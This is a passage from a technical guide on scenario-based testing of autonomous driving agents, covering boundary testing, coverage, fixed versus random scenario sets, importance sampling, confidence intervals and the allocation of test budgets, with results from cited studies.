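For example, an agent might try to merge ahead of a car on the main road. It needs four seconds to reach the merge point, and the other car is approaching at the speed limit of 15 metres per second, so the agent can go first only if that car is at least 60 metres away. If the agent reaches the merge point at 10 metres per second and needs 12 metres to stop, any stationary car further along the road must be at least 12 metres past that point. Distances of 60 and 12 metres therefore make the hardest scenario in which going first is still safe. An agent that handles this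 scenario should also handle distances of 80 and 20 metres.

Li and colleagues varied these two distances in merges, lane changes and two kinds of junction crossing. Five of the eight agents passed at least one scenario but failed an easier one. These reversals made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the scenarios in the types where they occurred. All four end-to-end agents, in which neural networks turn sensor data more or less directly into driving decisions, had reversals in at least one scenario type. Of the four agents built from separate modules, only Apollo had any, in 3.9% of lane changes.

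Failures near the limit of what was possible were far more common. All eight agents had them in at least two scenario types, and Transfuser had them in 71.5% of the scenarios at crossings with give-way signs. Boundary testing is therefore a good way to find faults, but it can't certify the easier scenarios, where reversals are rare and no pattern predicts them.

Related studies report similar findings. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that each of the four agents failed some scenario but passed a harder one. It also notes that an agent that ignores red lights may appear to behave almost correctly at traffic lights, and that a test of only difficult scenarios may not expose this. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports irrational choices by modular agents and concludes that such anomalies make it extremely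 difficult to find faults systematically.

Even details that should not matter can change an agent's decision. Li and colleagues describe agents that pass a scenario but fail it after someone rotates the whole layout on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. Another agent, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first, the agent waited for both. Few testers would include the road's compass direction or an extra car at the back as a parameter.

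One long run also does not necessarily cover all the situations it passes through. A car braking from 30 metres per second passes through 27.5 on its way to a stop, but for seven of the eight agents, a successful stop from 30 did not cover braking from 27.5. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 than when it reached that speed while already braking.

All these results come from open agents in simulation, and commercial software may be more consistent. A tester who wants to skip the easier scenarios should first run a sample of them and count the reversals.

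### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) deliberately put faults into an agent to find out whether coverage helps at all. The agent had to find a target on a small road network without hitting anything, leaving the road or straying into the other lane. They used seven faults that were easy to trigger, such as halving the distance at which the car could see road markings.

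They defined coverage by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Six levels for each gave 216 cells. The coverage-driven method generated 20,000 random maps and ran one only if its cell was still empty. The random method ran every map it generated, and stopped after the same amount of computing time. Both ran each map once with each fault. These are averages over five repetitions:

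| | Coverage-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | 80% | 36% |
| Faults found at least once | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Share of maps that exposed all seven | about 27% | about 20% |

A slightly larger share of the coverage-driven maps exposed every fault, but there were fewer maps in total. Multiplying the number of maps by that share gives about 46 that exposed every fault, against 44 for random testing. In the same computing time, coverage-driven testing filled more than twice as many cells but produced almost no more maps that exposed every fault.

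Even the advantage per map may have little to do with variety. The coverage-driven maps tended to have longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake, and the largest differences were for the two faults that occur only during overtaking. About a third of runs had an accident even when none of the planted faults was active, so some faults were counted as found by coincidence. In further trials with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how many runs found a fault.

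A cell is useful only if the agent behaves in much the same way across the scenarios inside it, but these three distances had little connection to most of the faults. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults appear only under unusual combinations of conditions. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

### Why full coverage gives no failure rate

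Coverage measures which cells a test has visited, while a failure rate depends on how often the agent fails in each cell and how often that cell occurs on the road. Suppose two agents are tested in all ten highD categories and each fails in only one. If the first fails when following a car at steady speed and the second when merging into an occupied lane, both have full coverage and one failed category, but the first agent fails in a situation that is 125 times as common.

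A run can also fill a cell without testing the agent. Li and colleagues analyse a merge in which both cars keep the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by ten metres or less. If a tester draws each distance uniformly at random from a 100-metre range, an agent that ignores other traffic will pass 81% of the runs. They therefore count a scenario as relevant only if the agent must change its speed to stay safe.

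Near-copies distort the count of failures in the same way. Li and colleagues cite DoppelTest, a test generator that produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in an accident. Only four of those were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect the agent's driving.

Companies must decide when to stop testing, but none of the nine practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described an established way to tell when scenario coverage is enough. The practitioners came from nine companies in six countries.

 

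Some of the nine interviewees set requirements or coverage targets in advance. Others kept testing until further driving data showed nothing unexpected, or released the software in stages with a mileage target for each. Several admitted that how much they test also depends on engineering judgement, time and budget. One interviewee, who had nine years of experience and used structured safety arguments, still found it hard to say how much road data is enough. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers or their partners, so the sample may not represent the industry.

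## Choosing between fixed and random scenarios

A failure rate refers to a set of scenarios, so its meaning depends on how the tester chose them. The example agent in the cut-in class crashes in 21.6% of the scenarios in the coarse grid. If a program draws the speeds and the gap uniformly at random from the same ranges, the agent crashes in about 13% of the draws. If only one cut-in in twenty on the road has a speed difference above 20 km/h, and nothing else changes, the same agent crashes in about 1.2% of draws from that distribution.

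### Fixed lists

A tester can build a fixed list from a grid, from a sweep or by hand. A sweep varies one parameter and holds the others constant. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the example agent needs a gap of 23.5 metres to avoid a crash. In a sweep of gaps from 10 to 60 metres in steps of 10, it crashes in two of six runs, or 33%. If the sweep continues to 110 metres, it crashes in two of eleven, or 18%. Both sweeps locate the boundary equally well, but the crash rate depends on where the tester stops.

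People choose the scenarios in a curated list, such as Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a more systematic way to choose. For each possible cut-in, they calculate how hard the agent must brake to avoid a collision and compare that with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. They leave out trivial cases and cases where a collision is unavoidable, and place the remaining ones most densely where the risk is high. A high-risk case demands harder braking than about 99% of the recorded cut-ins did.

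*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving agent. The test had 14 lists, one for each driving skill, with 33 to 99 cases per list and three runs per case. Autoware never crashed on six of the lists. On the other eight, its crash rate ranged from 2.6% of runs (turning left across oncoming traffic) to 78.8% (a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk). The crash rate across all 14 lists combined was about 22%.

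That 22% is the share of these runs that failed. It shows how Autoware handles hard cases but, like any rate from staged scenarios, does not estimate the probability of a crash on the road.

Passing a fixed list of scenarios also proves less than it seems to. Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to each skill, assuming that an agent that passes one case will probably pass neighbouring cases. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure among those neighbouring cases to zero. Such assumptions can be wrong, as some of Li and Sifakis's agents passed a hard scenario and failed an easier one.

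### Random draws

Whether a random set comes from parameter distributions or from a traffic generator, its failure rate estimates

failure probability = sum over all scenarios of (chance that the generator produces the scenario) × (1 if the agent fails in it, otherwise 0)

With continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral. Zhao and colleagues define the quantity using the frequencies of real driving. A tester who uses a generator gets the generator's frequencies instead, so the result describes real exposure only if those frequencies match real driving.

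Checking whether simulated traffic matches real traffic requires data from outside the simulator. For the random half of their assessment, Liu and colleagues simulated traffic on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooked a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crash types resembled real statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan crash data. This agreement is encouraging, but it is partly a result of that adjustment. The researchers had no road data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

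Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps in this traffic. It crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Unlike the 22% from the fixed lists, this figure can be compared with a human crash rate. It leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception, because the simulator gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles.

With plain random traffic, most of those laps would have been uneventful, so Liu and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a hazard occurs in one lap out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 laps with unaltered traffic would probably never include it. If the generator raises the frequency to one in ten, the same test contains about 100 laps with the hazard, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If the agent crashes in 30 of them, the estimated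 crash rate from this hazard is 30 × 0.001 / 1,000, or three crashes per 100,000 laps.

The generator needs an estimate of which events are dangerous before it can make them more common. Liu and colleagues' version uses a model of human driving in place of the agent being tested, so it does little to speed up the search for failures that human drivers don't have.

### Frozen draws, replays and small variations

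Many test sets combine a fixed part with a random one. The simplest way is to draw scenarios at random once, store the seeds, and give every agent the same draws. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) stored the random starting positions of their simulated pedestrians so that each experiment began from identical conditions. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) defined a test case as both a starting state and the key that determines every later pseudo-random choice in the simulator, and had each agent take its most likely action.

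If developers store a set of randomly generated scenarios and reuse it, the agent's failure rate on that set is at first a fair estimate of its failure probability on new scenarios from the same generator. It stops being one when developers use the stored scenarios to improve the agent. If an agent fails 10 of 200 stored scenarios and its developers patch those ten one by one, its failure rate on the stored set falls from 5% to zero, but its failure rate on newly generated scenarios may hardly change.

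Replays take the scenarios from recorded traffic. In one mode of nuPlan, a benchmark built from real drives, the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements while the agent drives freely. The result estimates how often the agent would fail in similar situations if nobody responded to it. This estimate applies to the recorded roads in general only if the tester doesn't hand-pick the recordings. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested agents on two nuPlan sets covering the same 14 scenario types, one random and one chosen for difficulty. With nuPlan's standard reacting traffic, the agent PDM-Closed scored 91.6 out of 100 on the random set and 75.2 on the difficult one.

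A tester can also design a few scenarios and vary each one slightly at random. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for agents that drive from camera images. It uses 14 recorded street sequences and inserts a vehicle that the agent would hit after about four seconds if it did nothing. The vehicle is stationary in the lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. NeuroNCAP runs each scenario 100 times with a fixed seed, slightly changing the vehicle's position, angle and speed each time.

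| Agent | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: brake if an object is less than two seconds ahead | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD, network output only | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with a collision-avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with a collision-avoidance step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

These rates estimate the chance of failure within the range of variations the designers allowed for each scenario. The variations keep a single lucky or unlucky placement from deciding the result, but 100 runs on one street are still much less varied than runs on 100 different streets. The rates also show why a designed scenario can be valuable even if it isn't meant to be realistic. UniAD and VAD had done well on ordinary recorded driving, but the network on its own could not reliably avoid a parked car.

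### Which method leaves fewer failures behind?

A tester can spread test runs over scenario classes or draw them at random from traffic, and the better choice depends on where the faults are. Zhao and colleagues compare the two methods with a model adapted from software-reliability research.

Suppose the agent has one fault, and a scenario drawn at random from real traffic triggers it with probability q. The tester runs t random scenarios. If any of them triggers the fault, engineers repair it completely and the failure probability drops to zero. All t scenarios miss the fault with probability (1 − q)^t, in which case the agent still fails with probability q. The expected failure probability after testing is therefore

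q(1 − q)^t

In testing by class, the tester runs t₁ scenarios from the first class, t₂ from the second, and so on up to class n. Let d₁ be the chance that one test from the first class triggers the fault, and likewise for the others. The expected failure probability is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

In the first of two cases that Zhao and colleagues work through, the fault is spread evenly over all classes, as a perception error might be. Every test by class then has the same chance d of triggering it, and testing by class does better exactly when d is greater than q. This means the tester must be better than chance at picking scenarios that trigger the fault.

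In the second case, the fault exists in only one class, and the tester divides the t runs equally among the n classes. A run in that class is equally likely to trigger the fault under either method, so the comparison depends only on how many runs the class gets. Equal division gives it t/n runs, while random testing gives it t multiplied by the class's share of real traffic. Testing by class is therefore better if the class makes up much less than 1/n of traffic, and random testing is better if it makes up much more.

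The following figures assume 1,000 tests and 20 classes, or 50 tests per class. When the fault is confined to one class, it affects 2% of that class's scenarios.

| Fault | Failures per million road scenarios before testing | After random tests | After tests by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out; tests by class trigger it 0.3% of the time | 1,000 | 368 | 50 |
| Spread out; tests by class trigger it 0.05% of the time | 1,000 | 368 | 606 |
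| In one class with 0.5% of traffic | 100 | 90 | 36 |
| In one class with 20% of traffic | 4,000 | 73 | 1,457 |

In the last two rows, dividing the tests equally among classes prevents 54 more failures per million scenarios than random testing if the fault is in the rare class, but leaves 1,384 more if it is in the common class. A tester who doesn't know where the fault is can split the budget between the two methods, with 500 random tests and 25 per class. This leaves 57 failures per million scenarios if the fault is in the rare class and 325 if it is in the common one, which avoids the worst result in both cases.

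These comparisons count all failures equally, but a rare class of fatal crashes could justify its 50 tests even though it adds little to the total. The simplified model also includes only one fault, and repairs always succeed without introducing new ones. Real repairs can fail or create new faults, but this affects both methods, and the basic trade-off between targeting tests and sampling by exposure remains.

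### How each kind of test set misleads

Developers who test on the same scenarios for months can end up with an agent tuned to those scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures this effect with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an altered version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned agents, success rates were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes than on the standard ones. PlanT 2.0 fell from 85.0% to 58.0% and TransFuser++ from 78.5% to 61.1%, which reversed their ranking.

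The score of a rule-based agent that the researchers had extended to handle the new scenarios fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the altered routes were passable. Some alterations were much harder, including a wall across the road with a picture of a road on it, so tuning doesn't explain all of the learned agents' loss. The most informative alterations are those that should make no difference, such as a traffic cone in the next lane.

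Testing an agent in a town it trained on can also inflate its score. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker and colleagues retrained their agent without data from the town used in CARLA's official validation routes, and its score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The town had supplied almost 40% of the training data, so the loss of variety may explain part of the drop.

If a hazard occurs in one lap out of 10,000, a test of 3,500 ordinary random laps has a 70% chance of missing it, and the failure rate won't show the omission. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) examined which situations random traffic produces. The researchers listed 15 traffic configurations in which rules based on Virginia's driving law apply, then placed vehicles at random in CARLA. In 80 runs, only two or three of the 15 occurred, depending on which agent was driving. With ten times as many vehicles, five occurred. When the researchers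 built the scenes deliberately, 80 runs covered 12.

Neither random version put the agent at a junction with an emergency vehicle that had its lights on. Adding traffic can make some situations rarer, such as lane changes, because a crowded road leaves little room for them. A tester can find missing or rare classes by sorting the random runs into classes afterwards and counting the runs in each. The tester can't estimate a failure rate for a class with no runs, even if the overall result is good.

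In a random scenario, the agent may never need to react to traffic. Chance and colleagues simulated a car that drove straight ahead at constant speed, and counted the runs in which a pedestrian stepped into its path far enough away that a working agent could have avoided a collision. This happened in 42.7% of runs with three pedestrians moving at random, and in 85.5% when the pedestrians crossed as the car came near.

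The other 57.3% of the random runs could not distinguish a careful agent from one with no brakes. If an agent collides in 5% of all runs in such a test, it has failed almost 12% of the runs that required it to act. Testing a deliberately poor agent reveals this problem, and also reveals ranges that are too easy. If an inactive agent scores 90%, a real agent's 95% is a poor result. Chance and colleagues found that adding random pedestrians also narrowed the gap, but those pedestrians moved into the road in ways that real ones seldom do.

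Liu and colleagues' cut-in car keeps its speed whatever the agent does, which makes the scenario easier to reproduce on a physical track. The inserted vehicle in Ljungbergh and colleagues' tests also follows a set path. Such scripts are reasonable for testing an emergency response, but they distort any situation that drivers normally resolve by adjusting to each other. For example, a replayed car may hit an agent that a human driver would have let in.

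The remedy is to run the same scenarios with reacting traffic and compare the scores. *MDG* (2025), a paper on simulating groups of road users, reports that the learned agent Diffusion Planner scores 89.87 on one nuPlan set with replayed traffic and 82.80 with reacting traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the car ahead, rises from 75.60 to 77.33, which narrows the gap between them from about 14 points to about 5.

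Traffic that reacts to the agent can also be unrealistic. nuPlan's reacting cars use the Intelligent Driver Model, so they keep to the middle of their lanes and respond only to the vehicle in front. Peng and colleagues instead used a model trained on recorded driving to control the cars that interact most with the agent. On the difficult set, the score of PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The leader changed even though every scenario began the same way.

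Peng and colleagues also replayed the human drivers' recorded paths as if they were an agent. The paths scored 68.8 among the rule-based cars and 85.9 among the cars driven by a learned model, which suggests that the rule-based cars were causing many of the failures. But learned traffic may favour agents trained on similar data, and Diffusion Planner uses the same basic technique as the new traffic model. A ranking is therefore more convincing if it holds in both kinds of traffic.

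### Which to use

**To find faults**, it is best to use both fixed and random scenarios. Lists of hard but passable scenarios are the quickest way to expose weaknesses that someone has thought of, and random traffic can reveal those that nobody has. In Liu and colleagues' random laps, Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after another car edged into its path. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, which probably nobody would have thought to list. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

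To check a new version, developers should run the old and new software on the same fixed list of scenarios, with the same seeds, and include every scenario that has ever exposed a fault. If the old version consistently passes a scenario that the new one consistently fails, engineers know where to look for the problem. Developers should also test each new version on a fresh batch of random scenarios. If results keep improving on the fixed list but not on the fresh scenarios, the developers are tuning the software to the list.

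To estimate risk, testers should draw scenarios at random from a generator checked against road data, and use importance sampling for rare hazards. Developers must not have used these scenarios for repairs. Fixed lists are unsuitable, but a tester who draws randomly within each class and knows how often each class occurs on the road can combine the class rates into an estimate.

**To rank agents**, testers should give them all the same frozen random draws and keep the seeds secret until the developers have submitted their software. To leave out scenarios that cannot separate the agents, Betten and colleagues keep a scenario only if at least one agent in a reference group passes it, and prefer those that most of the group fails. This selection separates the agents more clearly, but the failure rate no longer describes the generator's traffic. The draws should come from the kind of driving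 the ranking is meant to cover, because an agent can lead in one kind and not in another. In the 2021 lane-changing study, the agent that won in random traffic came third on the fixed list.

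## How many scenarios a class needs

If a tester draws scenarios at random from a class, the results support a statement about the whole class, including the scenarios nobody ran. With few runs, that statement is very weak, because even five runs without a crash are compatible with an agent that crashes almost half the time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws n concrete scenarios independently from one class and runs each of them once. If the agent's failure rate in the class is p, the chance of exactly k failures is the binomial probability

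P(k failures) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

For k = 0 this reduces to (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for miles without a fatal crash. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
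| 100 | 3.0% |
| 231 | 1.3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For about 30 runs or more, the bound is close to 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many runs. An agent whose failure rate is at or above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of completing all n runs without a failure. This does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound.

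Good agents often fail this kind of test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 74%.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains why the zero-failure rule in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, does not allow a tester to add runs after a failure until the record looks good again. For the 1% limit, a tester can plan from the start to accept one failure in 473 runs or two in 628. But if the tester plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A second extension to 628 runs raises this to 9.3%.

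### Intervals when some runs fail

The textbook 95% interval for a failure rate f observed in n runs is f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). For two failures in 25 runs, the interval runs from −3% to 19%. For no failures, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on simulated tests of language models with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

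They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every failure rate that is statistically compatible with the result:

[f + z²/(2n) ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For two failures in 25 runs, f is 0.08 and the formula gives (0.157 ± 0.131) / 1.154, or about 2% to 25%. The interval extends much farther above the observed 8% than below it, because a failure rate cannot be negative.

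The Wilson interval is also an approximation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, is usually within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal 95%, but can drop to 89% in an extreme case with 11 runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval almost always has at least 95% coverage, but it is wider. For two failures in 25, it runs from 1% to 26%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious for general use, but it is a reasonable choice for a safety claim, where an interval that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide.

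The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed. Estimating a low failure rate to within half its value requires about 15 failures, which takes roughly 750 runs at a rate of 2% and about 7,700 at 0.2%.

### What five routes can show

If the five routes in each of Bench2Drive's 44 scenario types were a random sample of that type, the Wilson intervals would be:

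| Failures in five routes | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 43% |
| 1 | 4% to 62% |
| 2 | 12% to 77% |
| 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 5 | 57% to 100% |

The first row differs slightly from the 45% bound above because the Wilson interval is approximate and allows for error in both directions. An agent that fails no routes of a type and one that fails three could easily have the same underlying failure rate.

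Robotics has the same problem. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, runs each task ten times, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It therefore reports totals across tasks and recommends at least 100 runs per task for conclusions about single tasks. Applying that standard to Bench2Drive's 44 scenario classes would require 4,400 routes.

Success rates over all 220 routes are much more precise. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, PLUTO succeeds on 79 routes (35.91%), which gives an interval of 30% to 42%. Drive-JEPA, an agent that drives from camera images, succeeds on 81. Chance could easily explain that two-route difference, but not HiP-AD's much larger lead, with 152 successes.

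*Judge, Then Drive* (2026) shrinks the benchmark further, to one hand-picked route per type. To validate the smaller set, it reports that its agent succeeds on 72.73% of these 44 routes and 73.33% of the full set. But 32 successes in 44 are compatible with any rate from 58% to 84%, so the close match could be a coincidence. The researchers also picked challenging routes over trivial ones, which should have lowered the success rate. The smaller set may still be useful for quick checks during development, but passing one route gives almost no information about how reliably the agent handles that type.

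*TrajWAM* (2026) uses 120 of the routes, two or three per type, and estimates its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new sets of routes from the existing ones. It draws within each type, so every new set keeps the same mix of types. This is better than treating all 120 routes as interchangeable. However, if all the routes of a type have the same result, every redraw reproduces it, so the estimate includes no uncertainty about that type's average.

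### Telling two agents apart

A comparison takes more runs than an estimate because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a tester runs each agent on its own random draw of scenarios and looks for a difference at the 5% significance level. If the agents are equally good, the test then declares a difference in 5% of cases. Its power is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. For a power of 80%, each agent needs about

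n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. For 2% and 4%, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

| True failure rates | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |

In every row, one agent fails twice as often as the other, but the number of runs needed to tell them apart rises almost sixtyfold from top to bottom. With only 25 runs each, the agent with the 2% failure rate would fail less often than the one with the 4% rate in just 47% of tests. The two would tie in 35%, and the worse agent would come out ahead in 18%.

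Running both agents on the same scenarios and comparing their results in pairs can reduce these numbers, though not always by much. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, calculates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 paired runs, and found that tests in its field typically use 10 to 20.

A tester can also save runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, provided the statistical method allows for repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops such a sequential method for comparing robots. The method also works with measures more informative than pass or fail, which can reduce the number of runs further. For a driving agent, the smallest distance to another car could be such a measure, although a larger average distance does not guarantee fewer crashes.

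### When the intervals do not apply

All these formulas assume independent random draws, but a fixed grid is not a random sample. The example agent crashed in 35 of the 162 coarse-grid cut-ins. With a repeatable simulator and agent, another test on the same grid would give 35 again, so the 21.6% crash rate is exact for those points and needs no confidence interval. The test does not show how the agent behaves between those points.

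A tester who applied the Wilson formula anyway would get an interval of 16% to 29%. The agent's failure rate for scenarios drawn uniformly from the same ranges is about 13%, outside that interval. The formula accounts for chance variation in random draws, but the grid's error comes from having too many points on the dangerous edge of the ranges. The tester can instead use the 162 runs for random draws from the class, for which the interval is valid.

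Passing every run on a grid of scenarios gives no upper bound on an agent's failure rate unless the agent behaves consistently from one scenario to the next. Many of the agents that Li and colleagues tested did not.

Curated lists such as Bench2Drive have the same problem as grids. An interval computed from Bench2Drive's five routes per type is best read as a sign of how little five results can establish, not as an estimate of the agent's failure rate on real roads or even in other CARLA towns.

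Randomly drawn runs may also not be fully independent. If a tester picks five streets at random and runs five cut-ins on each, an agent that misreads the lane markings on one street may fail all five runs there. If m runs share a street and the correlation between their results is r, then n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 25 runs carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters still gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples, so it is better to use more streets with fewer runs on each.

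Repeated runs of one concrete scenario measure how often the agent fails in that scenario but add little information about the rest of the class. An interval also describes only the particular trained agent tested. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 three times with different seeds, and its success rate on Bench2Drive averaged 83.8% with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. Comparing training methods also requires accounting for this variation.

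### Dividing a budget among classes

The simplest way to divide the runs is to give every class the same number. This suits a tester who wants to find the agent's weakest class, because each class's rate is then about equally likely to be precise enough to act on.

Dividing the runs in proportion to exposure makes sense when every class must meet the same safety limit per hour of driving. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, calculate the acceptable failure rate of a class as

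acceptable failures per scenario = tolerable failures per hour / times the scenario occurs per hour

If the limit is one serious crash in 10 million hours, a scenario that occurs every hour may end in a serious crash at most once in 10 million runs, and one that occurs every thousand hours at most once in 10,000 runs. The common scenario therefore needs about 30 million runs without a serious crash, and the rare one about 30,000. The number of runs needed is proportional to how often the scenario occurs.

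The limit applies to each class separately, so how strict it is depends on how the classes are defined. Splitting a class into two equally common halves doubles the acceptable failure rate in each half.

For a common scenario, even an enormous test may not show whether an agent is safe enough. In Myers and Saigol's example, an agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit of one in 10 million still has a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a failure, so a clean record of that length doesn't prove that the agent is safe enough. Two failures wouldn't prove that it is too dangerous either, because an agent at the limit has a 26% chance of failing at least twice. Myers and Saigol give 18%, which is the chance of exactly two failures.

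A tester who wants the most precise exposure-weighted rate should use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It divides the runs in proportion to each class's weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail results, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

runs in class i = total runs × wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / sum of the same product over all classes

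The weight w here is the class's share of all scenarios on the road. With invented exposures and failure rates, 1,000 runs divide as follows:

| Class | Weight | Failure rate | Weight × standard deviation | Equal | By exposure | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | 80% | 0.5% | 0.0564 | 333 | 800 | 538 |
| Cut-in | 18% | 5% | 0.0392 | 333 | 180 | 374 |
| Stationary car appears suddenly | 2% | 30% | 0.0092 | 334 | 20 | 88 |
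| Standard error of the total rate | | | | 0.38 points | 0.41 points | 0.33 points |

The exposure-weighted failure rate is 1.9%. To match the precision of Neyman allocation, the tester would need about 1,310 runs with equal division and 1,520 with division by exposure. Division by exposure does worst here because it assigns 800 runs to a class with almost no failures. Neyman allocation is best only for estimating the overall failure rate. It assigns 88 runs to the stationary car, the class with by far the highest failure rate, and an engineer working on that fault would prefer the 334 from equal division.

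Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to find. Testers usually run a pilot first, spending a small part of the budget on rough estimates and dividing the rest accordingly. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, notes that the final estimate can include the pilot results. The paper divides its own runs in proportion to weight, which requires no such estimates. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates its estimates throughout the test and uses them to choose the class for each new run.

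Both approaches depend on the early estimates, and *Simulation Model Calibration with Dynamic Stratification and Adaptive Sampling* (2024) warns that the allocation can become erratic when these are poor. For example, a class with a 5% failure rate has a 36% chance of producing no failures in a pilot of 20 runs. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns it no further runs. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each class when planning avoids this zero estimate. Twenty clean runs then count as one failure in 22, or 4.5%. A minimum number of runs per class provides further protection.

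### Importance sampling for rare failures

Dividing the budget well cannot help much if failures are extremely rare within a class. In that case the tester can use importance sampling. If a scenario x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs

In the earlier example, the test made a hazard 1,000 times as common, and 30 crashes in 1,000 laps gave an estimate of three crashes per 100,000 laps. The standard error is about 18% of that estimate. Reaching the same precision with unaltered random traffic would take about a million laps.

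The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the agent also fails in a situation the test designer considered harmless, and this situation occurs in one lap in 1,000 on the road but one in 100,000 in the test. A test of 1,000 laps has a 99% chance of missing it. The estimated failure rate will then be too low, and its small standard error won't reveal the problem. If the failure does appear, its weight of 100 will dominate the estimate. A tester can limit both problems by drawing part of the sample from unaltered traffic, which keeps any situation from becoming much rarer in the test than on the road.

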